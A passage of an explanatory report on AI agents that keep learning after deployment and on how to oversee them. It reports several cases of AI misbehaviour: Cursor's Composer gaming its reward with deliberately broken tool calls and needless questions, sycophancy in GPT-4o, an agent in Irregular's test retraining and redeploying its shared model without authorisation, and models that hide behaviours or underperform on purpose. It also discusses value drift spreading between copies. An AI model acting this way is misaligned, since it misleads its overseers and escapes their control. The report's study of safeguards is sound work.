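A lesson could be accurate and still make the model worse in other ways. In 2025, Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which measure traits such as sycophancy inside a model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a trait corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and that software can find this direction from a plain description of the trait. It does so by comparing the activations when the model shows the trait with those when it doesn't:

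v = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it)

To screen training data, a developer runs each example through the model and computes a·v/‖v‖, which measures how far the model's activations a extend in the direction of v. Examples with unusually high scores are likely to push the model toward the trait, so the developer can remove them or have someone read them. The developer can also add v to the activations during training. Fitting the data then requires less change to the model in that direction, so it may not acquire the trait.

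Unlike FGSE and EDV, this filter is designed for training. It can also find examples whose wording looks harmless, because it measures the model's response to them. But it detects only traits that someone has built a vector for. The bad billing lesson is politely worded and has nothing to do with flattery or malice, so it would probably pass. A vector for cheating on tests might catch it, if the developer had built one.

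### Testing the whole agent

The remaining option is to accept an update provisionally and promote the new version only if it passes a full set of tests. The Two-Gate rule of Wang and colleagues is a strict form of this. Robotics offers practical experience, because a robot's program has to work in the world and comes with no ready-made tests. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a November 2026 survey by Li, Luo and colleagues, reports that a new skill usually has to pass an acceptance test before the system stores it. In the survey's illustration, an agent repairs a program for picking up a coffee pot and reruns it from fifty starting positions before adding the repair to a shared library.

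The reliability of such tests depends on the judge's accuracy. On one benchmark of robot tasks, the best of 13 judges based on vision-language models had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. If a judge wrongly accepts 23% of failures and its errors are independent, an agent that submits five faulty versions of a skill has a 73% chance of getting at least one accepted. Hand-written tests can be wrong too. About a quarter of the failures in an analysis of one robot system involved a success condition that the instructions omitted or contradicted. Li and colleagues want researchers to report how often their judges err and whether the agent can see the judge, which current papers rarely do.

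After an agent trains on its experience, developers would have to test the whole model, not just the new skill, because the update could affect anything. A full test would catch the bad billing lesson if it included faulty code and kept its own copy of the correct charges. The developer would then know that the new version was worse at billing but not which lesson caused the decline, and so would have to discard the whole round.

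### What filters miss

A lesson can be relevant and true but still unsafe. For example, the lesson that refunds earn high ratings misled agents in Shao and colleagues' experiments. A filter that checks only relevance and accuracy would not remove it. FGSE can reject unsafe shortcuts, such as a rule to obey urgent instructions in a tool's output, but only because its test cases included malicious instructions.

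A filter built from the agent's own model is likely to miss the errors that the agent tends to make. When Zhu and colleagues tested EDV with one model in every role, the agent succeeded on 86.6–87.1% of the shopping tasks, depending on the model, compared with 88.6% when the roles went to different models. This is only weak evidence that shared blind spots caused the difference, because the difference is small and different models also bring different skills to the attempts. Models from different companies may also share blind spots, since they learn from much of the same text.

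Filters can also become less reliable as the agent changes. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent can update its own update procedure. If the agent's current model screens its lessons, a bad round of training weakens the screening in the next round. Freezing the filter prevents this, but the filter may then no longer suit the updated model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors kept changing during pretraining before they stabilised. An agent's own updates are much smaller, so a vector may stay accurate for a long time, but a developer should rebuild it occasionally and compare the old and new versions.

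The most fundamental limit of filters is that some harm can't be found in any single item. A filter could check Absolute-Zero's coding problems one by one and correctly find nothing wrong, even though training on them weakened the models' refusals. Subliminal learning poses the same problem. Persona vectors might detect some of these effects, especially if the developer averages the scores over the whole dataset, which can reveal a tilt too slight to notice in one example. To catch the rest, the developer has to test the updated model, including on behavior unrelated to the training.

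### Combining filters

Developers can combine several filters. A relevance check that takes little compute could come first, then a vote by different models, then an attempt to refute the few lessons that remain, and finally a test of the whole agent. If each filter misses different errors, together they catch more than any one would alone, as seems to have happened with EDV's two reviewers. But each added filter can also discard good lessons. EDV's vote discarded 18% of the correct ones, and three independent filters that each keep 90% of good lessons would together keep only 73%.

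Developers can test a combination of filters by writing lessons they know are bad, mixing them with real ones and counting how many get through. If 12 of 100 planted lessons pass, the true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 7% and 20%. Repeating the test after each round of training would show whether the filter was getting weaker. The planted errors should include some that are relevant, popular and well written, like the billing lesson, because crude ones would make any filter look good. The count doesn't cover kinds of error nobody thought to plant, or harm that arises only from many lessons together.

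### The experiment that EvolveR proposed

None of the work on these systems included the experiment that Wu and colleagues proposed, which puts relevance weights on the words of the principles themselves. Chen and colleagues came closest, but their selector only chose the teacher's input. FGSE and EDV don't change the model's weights, and MoE-CL doesn't train on an agent's own lessons.

A fair test would compare the relevance weights with the same weights shuffled at random among the principles. Giving each principle a weight below 1 reduces how much the agent trains on retrieved text, so the score could recover just because the agent absorbed less. If both versions did equally well, the improvement would not come from relevance.

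## Systems that change while in use

The experiments described so far used tasks that researchers chose. Companies also change models based on real use, and a few have described what happened. Their accounts leave out much that an experiment would control, and the companies have products to defend, but the accounts cover more people and more kinds of behaviour than any benchmark.

### Two doubtful examples

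In March 2016, Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where anyone could talk to it. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages. It had sent more than 96,000 tweets by the time Microsoft suspended the account, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

Microsoft's Tay is better evidence of how quickly people will attack a public chatbot than of what happens when a model trains on its conversations. People often cite it as a system that learned bad behaviour from its users, and Fortune (2016) described its offensive tweets as based on what it had learned, but the evidence for this is thin. Microsoft blamed a coordinated group that had found a vulnerability. Engadget's *Microsoft shows what it learned from its Tay AI's racist tirade* (2016) reports that the vulnerability let the group make Tay repeat offensive statements, which a program can do without any change to its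 weights or memory. Some of the other tweets may have come from real learning, but Microsoft admitted only a "critical oversight" and, as Fortune noted, did not elaborate. These accounts don't establish whether Tay's weights changed, how often it updated whatever it stored, or whether anyone checked the updates.

MoE-CL, the system with a separate adapter for each task, is a doubtful example for a different reason. Nothing in the paper shows it updating itself while in service. Kang and colleagues call it self-evolving, and their abstract mentions real-world A/B testing at Tencent, which means comparing two versions of a system side by side, but this was the offline comparison with Tencent's production system.

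The effect on moderation could still be considerable, because Tencent reviews more than 200,000 texts a day. If the model handled all of them, human reviewers would have about 2,000 fewer texts a day for each extra percentage point decided automatically. On the video platform, the share the system could approve automatically rose from 5.3% to 15.5%, and the share it could block rose from 8.2% to 13.0%. On the social platform, automatic approvals fell slightly, from 22.2% to 20.6%, while automatic blocks rose from 12.0% to 16.8%.

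### An update shaped by user ratings

ChatGPT's users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, trained partly on those ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account of what went wrong.

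OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each one, its engineers tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them. Part of the training was reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

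Some invented figures show how easily this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of w and the primary signal has 1 − w, the scores are

honest: 0.8 − 0.3w  flattering: 0.6 + 0.3w

The honest answer scores higher as long as w is below one third. At w = 0.3 it scores 0.71 against 0.69, and at w = 0.4 it scores 0.68 against 0.72. A modest change in the weighting reverses which answer the training favours, even though the honest answer still scores higher on the primary signal.

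The ratings may not be the only cause. The same update changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. It didn't report retraining the model without the ratings, which would have isolated their effect. It found that stored memory of a user made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happens broadly. The explanation is still plausible, because Liu and colleagues found the same kind of effect when biased ratings from simulated users made a model more dishonest.

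The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, as did an A/B test with a small number of users, but some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests that OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and had research under way on related problems. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' reports because users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

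The A/B test was a poor check on this problem because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the company had just trained the model to earn better ratings. A model that has learned to please people will tend to do well on a test of whether people are pleased. A filter built from the agent's own model has the same weakness. The testers' unease was more useful because it didn't come from the ratings.

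OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users rate advice when they read it, often long before they find out whether it was any good.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users' reactions had changed the model's character in a way nobody intended, even though the system did not update itself. The company ran every step, and the previous version had been through months of testing and use and was still available.

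### A new version every five hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding agent model, Composer, on users' reactions far more often. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor described the method, which it calls real-time reinforcement learning, in March 2026. It had first used the method on another model, Tab. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new checkpoint, or saved version of the weights, as often as every five hours.

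Cursor runs each update cycle, and Composer doesn't decide what to learn. A cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint. Software turns the users' responses into rewards, and training uses them to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new version through its test suites, including its own coding benchmark, CursorBench. If the scores don't drop significantly, it releases the new version and starts again.

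Cursor trains on real sessions because simulated ones leave out the user. Coding agents usually train in artificial environments, and Jackson and colleagues note that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it. Short cycles keep the training on-policy, because the model being trained is nearly the same as the one that produced the data. Jackson and colleagues expect off-policy training to be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Their expectation is closer to Shenfeld and colleagues' view than to Chen and colleagues', but Cursor's training uses rewards where theirs used a teacher, so it doesn't show which view is right.

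In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the retrained model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency (the wait for a response) fell by 10.3%. These are real gains for a product with many users, but Jackson and colleagues give no error bars and don't say how many checkpoints produced them. The measures are also indirect. An edit that charges 20 cents instead of $20 may stay in the code until someone notices the error on a customer's invoice, and a shorter wait can mean the model works more efficiently or does less. The test compared the retrained model with the model before this training, so it doesn't show whether well-chosen notes would have helped as much.

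Even so, this is the best evidence from a working product that training on experience can improve an agent. Composer learns from its experience only through rewards for what it did, aggregated over many people, so no one has to write down a lesson. This avoids the problem of learning to recite principles, but it leaves no text for an engineer to read.

Such frequent releases make each check less reliable. At full speed, Cursor could release about 33 checkpoints in a week. Suppose each release lost 0.2 percentage points on some ability, too little for a test to detect. If testers compared each version only with the one before, they could approve every release while the model lost more than 6 points in a week. OpenAI needed about two days of real use to recognise its mistake with GPT-4o. In that time Cursor could release nine more versions, and the version before the latest might already have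 the same fault.

### Gaming the reward

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the developers intended. It is a particular danger in live training because a model can exploit a flaw anywhere in the process that collects data and turns it into rewards. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer.

Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Its model, Composer, learned to produce a broken call when it was likely to fail a task, which kept the failure from counting against it. If success scored 1 and failure scored −1, an honest attempt with probability p of success would score 2p − 1 on average. A discarded attempt would score 0, so breaking the call would be better whenever p was below one half. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

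The other case was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and there was no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward stopped the habit from growing. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

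Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will complain if it isn't, so each attempt to game the reward works like a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must make the model better.

That condition is hard to meet. Many people liked the sycophantic GPT-4o, at least in OpenAI's short trial, so users can reward what isn't good for them. Code is easier to check than personal advice, which helps Cursor. But a user who accepts an insecure function because it works has no reason to complain, and the function will be counted as a success. Composer's excessive questions showed up in a figure that Cursor was tracking, but a habit that didn't show up could last much longer. The only benchmark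 that Jackson and colleagues name among the checks before release is a coding one. They don't mention testing refusals, though Shao and colleagues found that refusals could decline during ordinary training on code.

### An agent that replaced its own model

People at OpenAI and Cursor decided that the model should train, but in a staged experiment published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, an agent made that decision itself. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes an increasingly common setting in which an organisation runs a model on its own computers for several jobs. The model was open-weights, meaning its developer had released the weights for others to run and modify.

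One copy of the model powered a coding agent, and another powered the application that the agent had to maintain. The application was a translator from plain English into kelp, a query language that Irregular had invented for the experiment. For example, a request to add a column holding the rating minus 1.09 should produce one line of kelp code. The translator initially scored 0% on the test queries.

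The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. They didn't mention training. The agent could change the application's code, but it also had the model's weights, training tools and the means to deploy a new model. It traced the wrong outputs to the model it shared with the translator, trained that model further and deployed the new version. From then on, the new version ran both the application and every later copy of the agent.

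More capable models were more likely to choose fine-tuning as the repair. Agents were also more likely to propose it when they had the weights and training tools available, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the application itself. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. Irregular summarises these results without giving rates, so they show what affects the behaviour but not how common it is.

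Fine-tuning was reasonable to try. Xu and colleagues expect frozen models to do badly with private conventions that were missing from their training data, and kelp is an extreme case. But a page of kelp grammar in the translator's prompt might also have worked, and it would have affected only the translator, while the new weights affected every service and agent that used the model.

The agent also chose the training data, and the effects were not limited to kelp. In Irregular's experiments, an updated model could learn sensitive information and later reproduce it without access to the source. In another test, the update removed a refusal that the model had learned. An engineer who checked only whether the translator now worked could have missed both problems.

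The agent could do all this because the researchers had given it the weights, the training tools and the means of deployment. The experiment doesn't show how many organisations do the same. Irregular observes that training a model and deploying it may each be legitimate, but nobody may have authorised the combined change. The billing agent's supplier could face the same problem if it asked the agent to stop the incorrect charges and gave it access to every tool.

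### Editing weights without training

A model may not need training tools to change its weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights editing them directly, with gradients switched off. The model's main fault was that it ran out of tokens before finishing many of its answers to mathematics problems, often because it was repeating itself.

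In each session, the model received its graded answers to practice problems. It could write code to read and change a copy of its weights, and could run itself up to 20 times to compare the edited copy with the original on the same problems. It could also read its hidden states, which are the activations between its layers.

In one session, the model compared its average hidden state on 20 answers that finished with the average on 20 that ran out of tokens. The difference gave a direction u, as with a persona vector. The model then changed two tables of weights in its eighth layer:

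W ← W − 0.05 uuᵀW

The edit removes 5% of uuᵀW, the part of W's output that lies along u. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, a small but statistically significant gain.

Fan and colleagues then added a check. Before the model could submit an edit, their software tested it once on reserved problems that the model couldn't read or use. The model saw the result and decided whether to submit the edit. In the first eight such sessions, it withdrew its edit five times and submitted it three times. The two best edits raised accuracy by 4.0 and 6.6 percentage points. The larger gain came from adding 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type, which led to fewer unfinished answers.

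The paper emphasises that the accuracy of the model in use only rose over these sessions. But every session started from the original weights, and each new edit replaced the last, so the edits did not build on one another. Three unrelated edits would appear in rising order of accuracy by chance one time in six. The experiment shows that a model can find a useful edit, but leaves open whether the edited model could then find another.

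To test whether the model could repair a damaged copy of itself, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one table in the copy's thirtieth layer with strong noise. The damaged copy solved none of the test problems. They told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupted, and let it examine and run the copy. The undamaged model found a weight 1,397 times as large as the typical one in its table. It then capped extreme weights in that table and 19 others, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original model. Capping the damaged table alone would have given 55.0%, so the other 19 changes lowered accuracy. The model had tested its repair only on written mathematics, but the repair also raised the copy's accuracy on six sets of image problems from 7.3% to 70.2%, about 83% of the original model's score.

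This was an easier problem than a model repairing itself while damaged, since a healthy copy did the reasoning and the fault stood out clearly. Even so, smaller models from the same family failed at it:

| Weights in the model | Editing its own weights | Repairing a damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | No edit | No edit |
| 4 billion | Withdrew its edits, which scored 0% in its own tests | 0.0% → 0.0% |
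| 9 billion | 47.5% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| 27 billion | 57.2% → 58.3% | 0.0% → 33.0% |

The 4- and 9-billion-weight models mostly added random noise to their weights and tried again when that failed. The 9-billion-weight model tested its edit only on problems it already got wrong, so the test could not reveal a loss of accuracy. It then submitted an edit that destroyed its ability to answer.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The repair results support this, though each model size had only one attempt. The comparison on undamaged weights is less even. The largest model withdrew its edit when it had the same token limit as the smaller ones. It succeeded in a later session, where a shorter limit allowed more tests.

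These edits are easier to read than most changes to weights. Anyone can read the line of code that adds 0.5 to a setting, and undo it, but the line doesn't show what else the edit affects. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusals in many language models depend on a single direction in the hidden states, and that removing it stops the model from refusing. The operation in the formula above partly removes a direction, so a model that chose its direction badly could weaken its refusals while trying to finish its answers. Fan and colleagues' main results cover mathematics and images, not safety. They recommend evaluating every such model for safety as well as for the task, and having a person confirm it before anyone uses it, though in their experiments the model decided whether to submit each edit.

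## Overseeing a model that keeps changing

A person approving an edited model needs evidence about the edited version. Most safety evidence comes from tests that a developer or a government institute ran on one set of weights before release. Those results apply to a later version only to the extent that it still behaves like the one they tested.

### Evaluations that expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that when a model learns from use, a test report on it becomes less reliable over time. It gives the example of CodeBot, a fictional coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns on the job for six months.

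In one scenario, CodeBot works with security researchers who have good reasons to discuss security flaws, and it gets better at exploiting such flaws without anyone intending it. In another, it becomes less willing to refuse. Some users respond to a refusal by saying they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it learns to give in, even to users who are lying, because an attacker who gets a working exploit is satisfied too. CodeBot might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions of a safety test and answer them more carefully.

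The Initiative's scenarios are hypothetical. The loss of refusals is the best supported, because Shao and colleagues measured it in models that trained on their own coding problems, though that training involved no users pushing back. The Initiative cites no case of a deployed model that learned from its users to recognise a test.

One response is to keep testing. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a keynote talk last updated in February 2026, Chan objects that current tests cost too much to repeat continually. If every Fortune 500 company had its own model that updated every minute, as in one of Chan's hypothetical cases, there would be 720,000 new versions a day. A model that repeatedly takes the same tests may also adapt to them, especially if the results feed back into its training. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a 2026 position paper by Pacchiardi,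 Paskov and colleagues, proposes switching learning off during each test. This stops the test from changing the weights, but if the developer then keeps only the updates that pass, the process still favours versions that are good at passing.

The Initiative's argument should cover memory as well as changes in weights. The Initiative excludes memory because a harmful document can be deleted, but Qiu (2026) warns in *Context Scaling* that stored context can change a system's behaviour after its weights have passed a safety evaluation. The experiments in which frozen models refused less often after collecting harmless lessons support this.

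In January 2026, the Initiative thought continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was still fairly far off. Cursor is already an intermediate case. It releases new versions as often as every five hours, although it tests each one first.

### How values might change

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in a 2026 sequence on the forum LessWrong, considers changes in an agent's goals as well as its skills. It first describes how developers lose control over what training teaches. Developers can choose a model's training tasks, remove those that encourage bad habits and add examples of good conduct, but a deployed agent learns from whatever work it gets. Deployment is in effect another stage of training, aimed at doing the job well.

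The post compares this with how jobs change people. People who bill by the hour, such as lawyers, can become less honest about how they spend their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulation. Similarly, a billing agent rewarded for reducing complaints might learn to write invoices that are hard to question. In experiments, models trained on insecure code became hostile in unrelated conversations. This suggests that bad habits learned on a job could spread beyond it, but the experiments don't show how often ordinary work would teach such habits.

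Values might also change when an agent reflects on them. The post borrows Richard Ngo's term "value systematization" for the process in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. For example, a person might start with ordinary moral intuitions and become a utilitarian. The result may be admirable, such as concern for animals, or monstrous, such as a plan to end suffering by killing everyone.

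An agent might begin such reflection because two of its goals conflict, such as when an honest answer would be unhelpful, or because it meets a situation where human preferences are unclear. Its developer may also ask for it. Anthropic, for example, says in its constitution for its Claude models that it hopes Claude will examine its core values and endorse them. An agent that learns can save its conclusions and build on them in later sessions.

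Several researchers disagree with the post about how likely this is, arguing that an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile. The post replies that planning often means questioning subgoals, so a capable agent will at least know how to question a goal. This is plausible, but an agent that knows how to question a goal won't necessarily question its instructions, and the post offers no experiment to test whether it would.

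The third route is from one copy of a model to another. Copies that learn on the job may share a memory or even weight updates. Several Claude Code agents working on the same task already share one instruction file. The post cites Alex Mallen's argument that a copy that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass on its values, so the values most likely to spread are also among the more dangerous. Chatbot personas have already spread indirectly, by persuading users to post prompts that recreate them elsewhere. If copies shared weight updates, a value could spread without any copy trying to pass it on, because every copy would receive the update.

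### Why bounds and legibility matter

According to the post, all these risks are much more severe when updates are unbounded and nobody can read them. Both properties are matters of degree. A bound limits how much a badly designed job can change the agent. If the agent stores what it learns as text, a monitoring program can notice a worrying new goal and a person can delete it. A filter can also check what the agent retained, which is more informative than checking everything it saw. Readable text probably helps somewhat less than this suggests, because agents often pay little attention to what their notes contain, and records that are harmless individually can be harmful together.

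Learning on the job could make oversight easier in some ways. If an agent's memory is readable, a monitor can see what the agent knows as well as its reasoning and actions. A commenter on the post suggested that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its values better than its output does, because those choices are harder to fake. Developers could also retrain an agent soon after it makes a mistake, which might work better than adding another instruction to its prompt. According to the post, though, a method that teaches skills well may not teach values equally well.

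Text has its own disadvantage because it is easy to copy. If everything an agent has learned is in a folder of files, the agent could send the folder elsewhere and start a new copy of itself without stealing any weights. The copy would still need a model to run on, but anyone can download an open-weight one. The post still describes opaque shared memory as the greater danger.

According to the post, AI companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public agents with unbounded and unreadable updates. They might use such agents internally for hard research and release tested snapshots of them. Competition from open-weight developers could change this if unbounded agents turned out to be much more capable.

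### Logs and distance limits

An update log records what a system learned from and when. Qiu wants deployments to record the source of everything they store, number the versions of memory and weights, and trace each harmful decision to the passage, tool output, memory entry or model update that preceded it. For robots, *Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording the model version, the instruction, the sensor readings, the action, the outcome and any human intervention.

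A log of notes is easy to use because it contains the sentence the agent added. A log of weight updates contains the training data, and an engineer could read all of it without seeing the problem, because ordinary coding data can weaken refusals. The supplier could still use this log to retrain an earlier version without a suspect batch and check whether the fault disappears. These proposals don't include any test of how often investigators would find the cause.

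The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also suggests a limit on how far a model may move from its tested version, with automatic re-testing when it goes too far. It doesn't say how to measure the distance. One natural measure is the KL divergence between the two versions' answers, averaged over a fixed set of prompts x:

d(θₜ) = averageₓ D(p(· | x; θₜ) ‖ p(· | x; θ₀))

Here θ₀ is the tested version, not just the previous one, and θₜ is the current one.

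An average can miss the changes that matter most. Suppose the tested model refuses a certain dangerous request 99% of the time and the current one refuses it 1% of the time. The divergence on that prompt is 4.5, but if it is one prompt in a thousand and nothing else has changed, the average is only 0.0045. Suppose another model has changed only in how it names variables, choosing the longer of two names 60% of the time instead of 50%, on every prompt. Its average divergence is 0.02, more than four times as large. A limit on average divergence strict enough to catch the lost refusal would also stop the harmless change.

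Developers could set a separate, stricter limit for prompts the model should refuse, though it would cover only the dangers they had thought of. In the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, the training method that moved the model less also made it forget less, which is some evidence that distance is worth measuring. But that doesn't show where to set a limit, and the Initiative doesn't describe any of its proposals as fully developed.

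### Fixed and changeable parts

Another proposal is to keep safety behaviour in a part of the system that doesn't learn. Chan draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine, who pictured beliefs as a web. Experience readily changes the beliefs at the edge, while logic and fundamental values near the centre hardly move. Chan asks whether existing methods could give a model a similar core, and mentions elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that earlier tasks depend on:

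L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

In this formula, θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To protect refusals, a developer would estimate F from examples of the model refusing.

An adapter on top of frozen weights already separates the two parts physically, but this guarantees only that the original model can be recovered. The model's answer depends on both parts together, so the adapter can cancel a refusal that the frozen weights alone would have given. Chan cites research suggesting that fine-tuning often adds a shallow wrapper around existing abilities, which gives some hope for a stable core. Other research Chan cites suggests that skills depend on a broad foundation and are hard to isolate, which makes such a core harder to build. Chan also asks how developers would make sure that the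 core holds the right values, since a protected mistake would be difficult to correct.

### Approval before release

The most familiar safeguard is to let the agent learn away from users and release a new version only after it passes testing. When learning changes a robot's weights, *Physical AI* recommends version control and regression testing, which checks that the robot can still do what it did before.

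A single average score is not enough to judge an update, because it can hide new failures. Suppose an update to a driving planner fixes 40 failures across 1,000 traffic situations but introduces 30 new ones. The planner's score rises by one percentage point, yet a car that was safe at a certain junction no longer is. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for successive updates to a deployed driving planner, therefore compares each update with the starting version and counts the cases that got worse. It also repeats training with another random seed to separate the effect of update order from random variation. The driving benchmarks it compares itself with do none of this. Its results can also depend on whether the test compares plans with recorded traffic or carries them out.

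Approval catches a faulty update only if the tests cover the fault and someone acts on the results. OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o passed the required checks, and the company released it even though some testers felt uneasy about it. Frequent updates make careful approval less practical, and personal updates make it even less practical because each user's agent is a different model.

Chan suggests some methods that need fewer resources. Classifiers can check outputs during use, and probes that read a model's activations can do this about as well as a language model with a fraction of the compute. In metamorphic testing, the tester checks a relation between answers without knowing the right answer. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws equally by day and by night, even if the laws change. For the billing agent, a tester could change a customer's name and check that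 the charge stays the same. Chan notes that researchers haven't applied these methods to continual learning, and doesn't expect them to be enough on their own.

### Rollback

If a bad update gets through, the company can restore a saved version, as OpenAI did when it replaced the faulty GPT-4o with its predecessor in about a day. Rollback is harder for an agent that has both a memory and changing weights. If the billing agent's supplier restores the old weights but leaves the faulty version's notes, the old model will read them and may repeat the fault. Qiu recommends separate rollbacks for memory and weights, each with its own audit trail.

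The supplier also has to know how far back to go. With 32 saved versions and a reliable test for the fault, it can find the first bad one in five tests by halving the range each time. This works if the fault appeared suddenly and then stayed. If the agent gradually refused less often, there is no first bad version, and someone has to decide how large a drop is acceptable. Restoring an old version also discards the useful lessons learned since, and it doesn't cancel invoices the agent has already sent.

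### Testing where learning leads

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that when a general-purpose system learns separately for each user, nobody can test it thoroughly after every step. They want evaluators to study the paths its learning can take.

An AI system's state z includes its context, memory and weights. Its answer to an input x comes from the distribution p(· | z, x), so the same question can get different answers as z changes. Because the state is too large to judge directly, evaluators would measure a behavioural profile, meaning what the system can do and what it tends to do. The sequence of profiles over time is the system's trajectory.

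To collect trajectories, evaluators would run copies of the system through long periods of simulated use. They could write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to the system, or let the system choose its own next step. At intervals they would pause the learning and measure the profile. They would use the results to train a predictive monitor, a model that forecasts the profile from the current state and the expected inputs. If the monitor forecast an unwanted change, a developer could intervene before the behaviour changed.

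This might fail for two reasons. Learning could be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow quickly. If the difference between two copies doubled every session, a difference of one part in a million would span the whole scale after 20 sessions, and no forecast could reach much further. Learning could also have several attractors, which are states that nearby trajectories move towards and stay near. If all the simulated trajectories ended in a harmless attractor, evaluators might never discover a harmful one elsewhere. A single trajectory can reveal either problem, but evaluators can't rule either out, however many they simulate.

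Even without these problems, rare outcomes are hard to exclude. If 100 simulated trajectories all end well, the true rate of bad ones could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With a million users, each with their own agent, that would be 30,000 agents. The estimate also assumes that real use resembles the simulation, and an attacker would deliberately make it differ.

Pacchiardi and colleagues report no experiment of their own, and earlier results are mixed. Testing Chen and colleagues' agents with their new lessons gave warning of a collapse one round ahead, but a 50-round trial of Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent would have ended before its behaviour changed around round 60.

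The paper recommends building systems that are easier to forecast. A developer could limit how much experience an agent accumulates before it must stop, or install a circuit-breaker that pauses or reverses learning when forecasts become unreliable. Contractive update rules are a more mathematical option. They bring two states closer together whenever both receive the same input:

‖U(z, x) − U(z′, x)‖ ≤ c‖z − z′‖, with c < 1

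Small differences then fade instead of growing. But the differences made by past experience fade too, so a strongly contractive agent would gradually forget what it learned earlier.

### Reading a weight change

Several of these safeguards would work better if engineers could read a weight update the way they read a note. Model diffing compares a model before and after training, and since 2025 some researchers have tried to express its results in plain language.

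Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how fine-tuning changed it. They produced 4,760 fine-tuned models, each of which brought up a particular topic, such as basketball, only when a message began with a secret code. They used 4,660 of these to train the adapter to name the topic. They tested it on the other 100. For one model with 4 billion weights, a judge gave the answers an average score of 4.76 out of 5 with the adapter and 1.21 without it.

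The skill was narrow. The same adapter scored 1.25 on fine-tunes that had learned a news story. Adapters trained to report the secret code got none of 100 right on any of five models. Recognising a code may be much easier than working backwards to it, just as a program can check a password without storing it. An engineer might therefore learn that an agent sometimes skips the billing tests without learning when it does so.

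Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used a larger model and far more varied training. They tested their adapter on 56 models that had hidden behaviours and had learned not to admit them. An investigating agent with the adapter identified the behaviour within ten guesses 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. Another model, trained to exploit 52 biases in a reward model, admitted 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it. The adapter never revealed the underlying aim of scoring well, which overseers would want to know about in an agent that learns from ratings.

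False alarms are a serious problem. The adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from two models that did underperform on purpose, but also in 15.8% of answers from comparable models that didn't. If 5% of updates had this fault, a single report of it would raise the probability that a given update had it to only about 10%.

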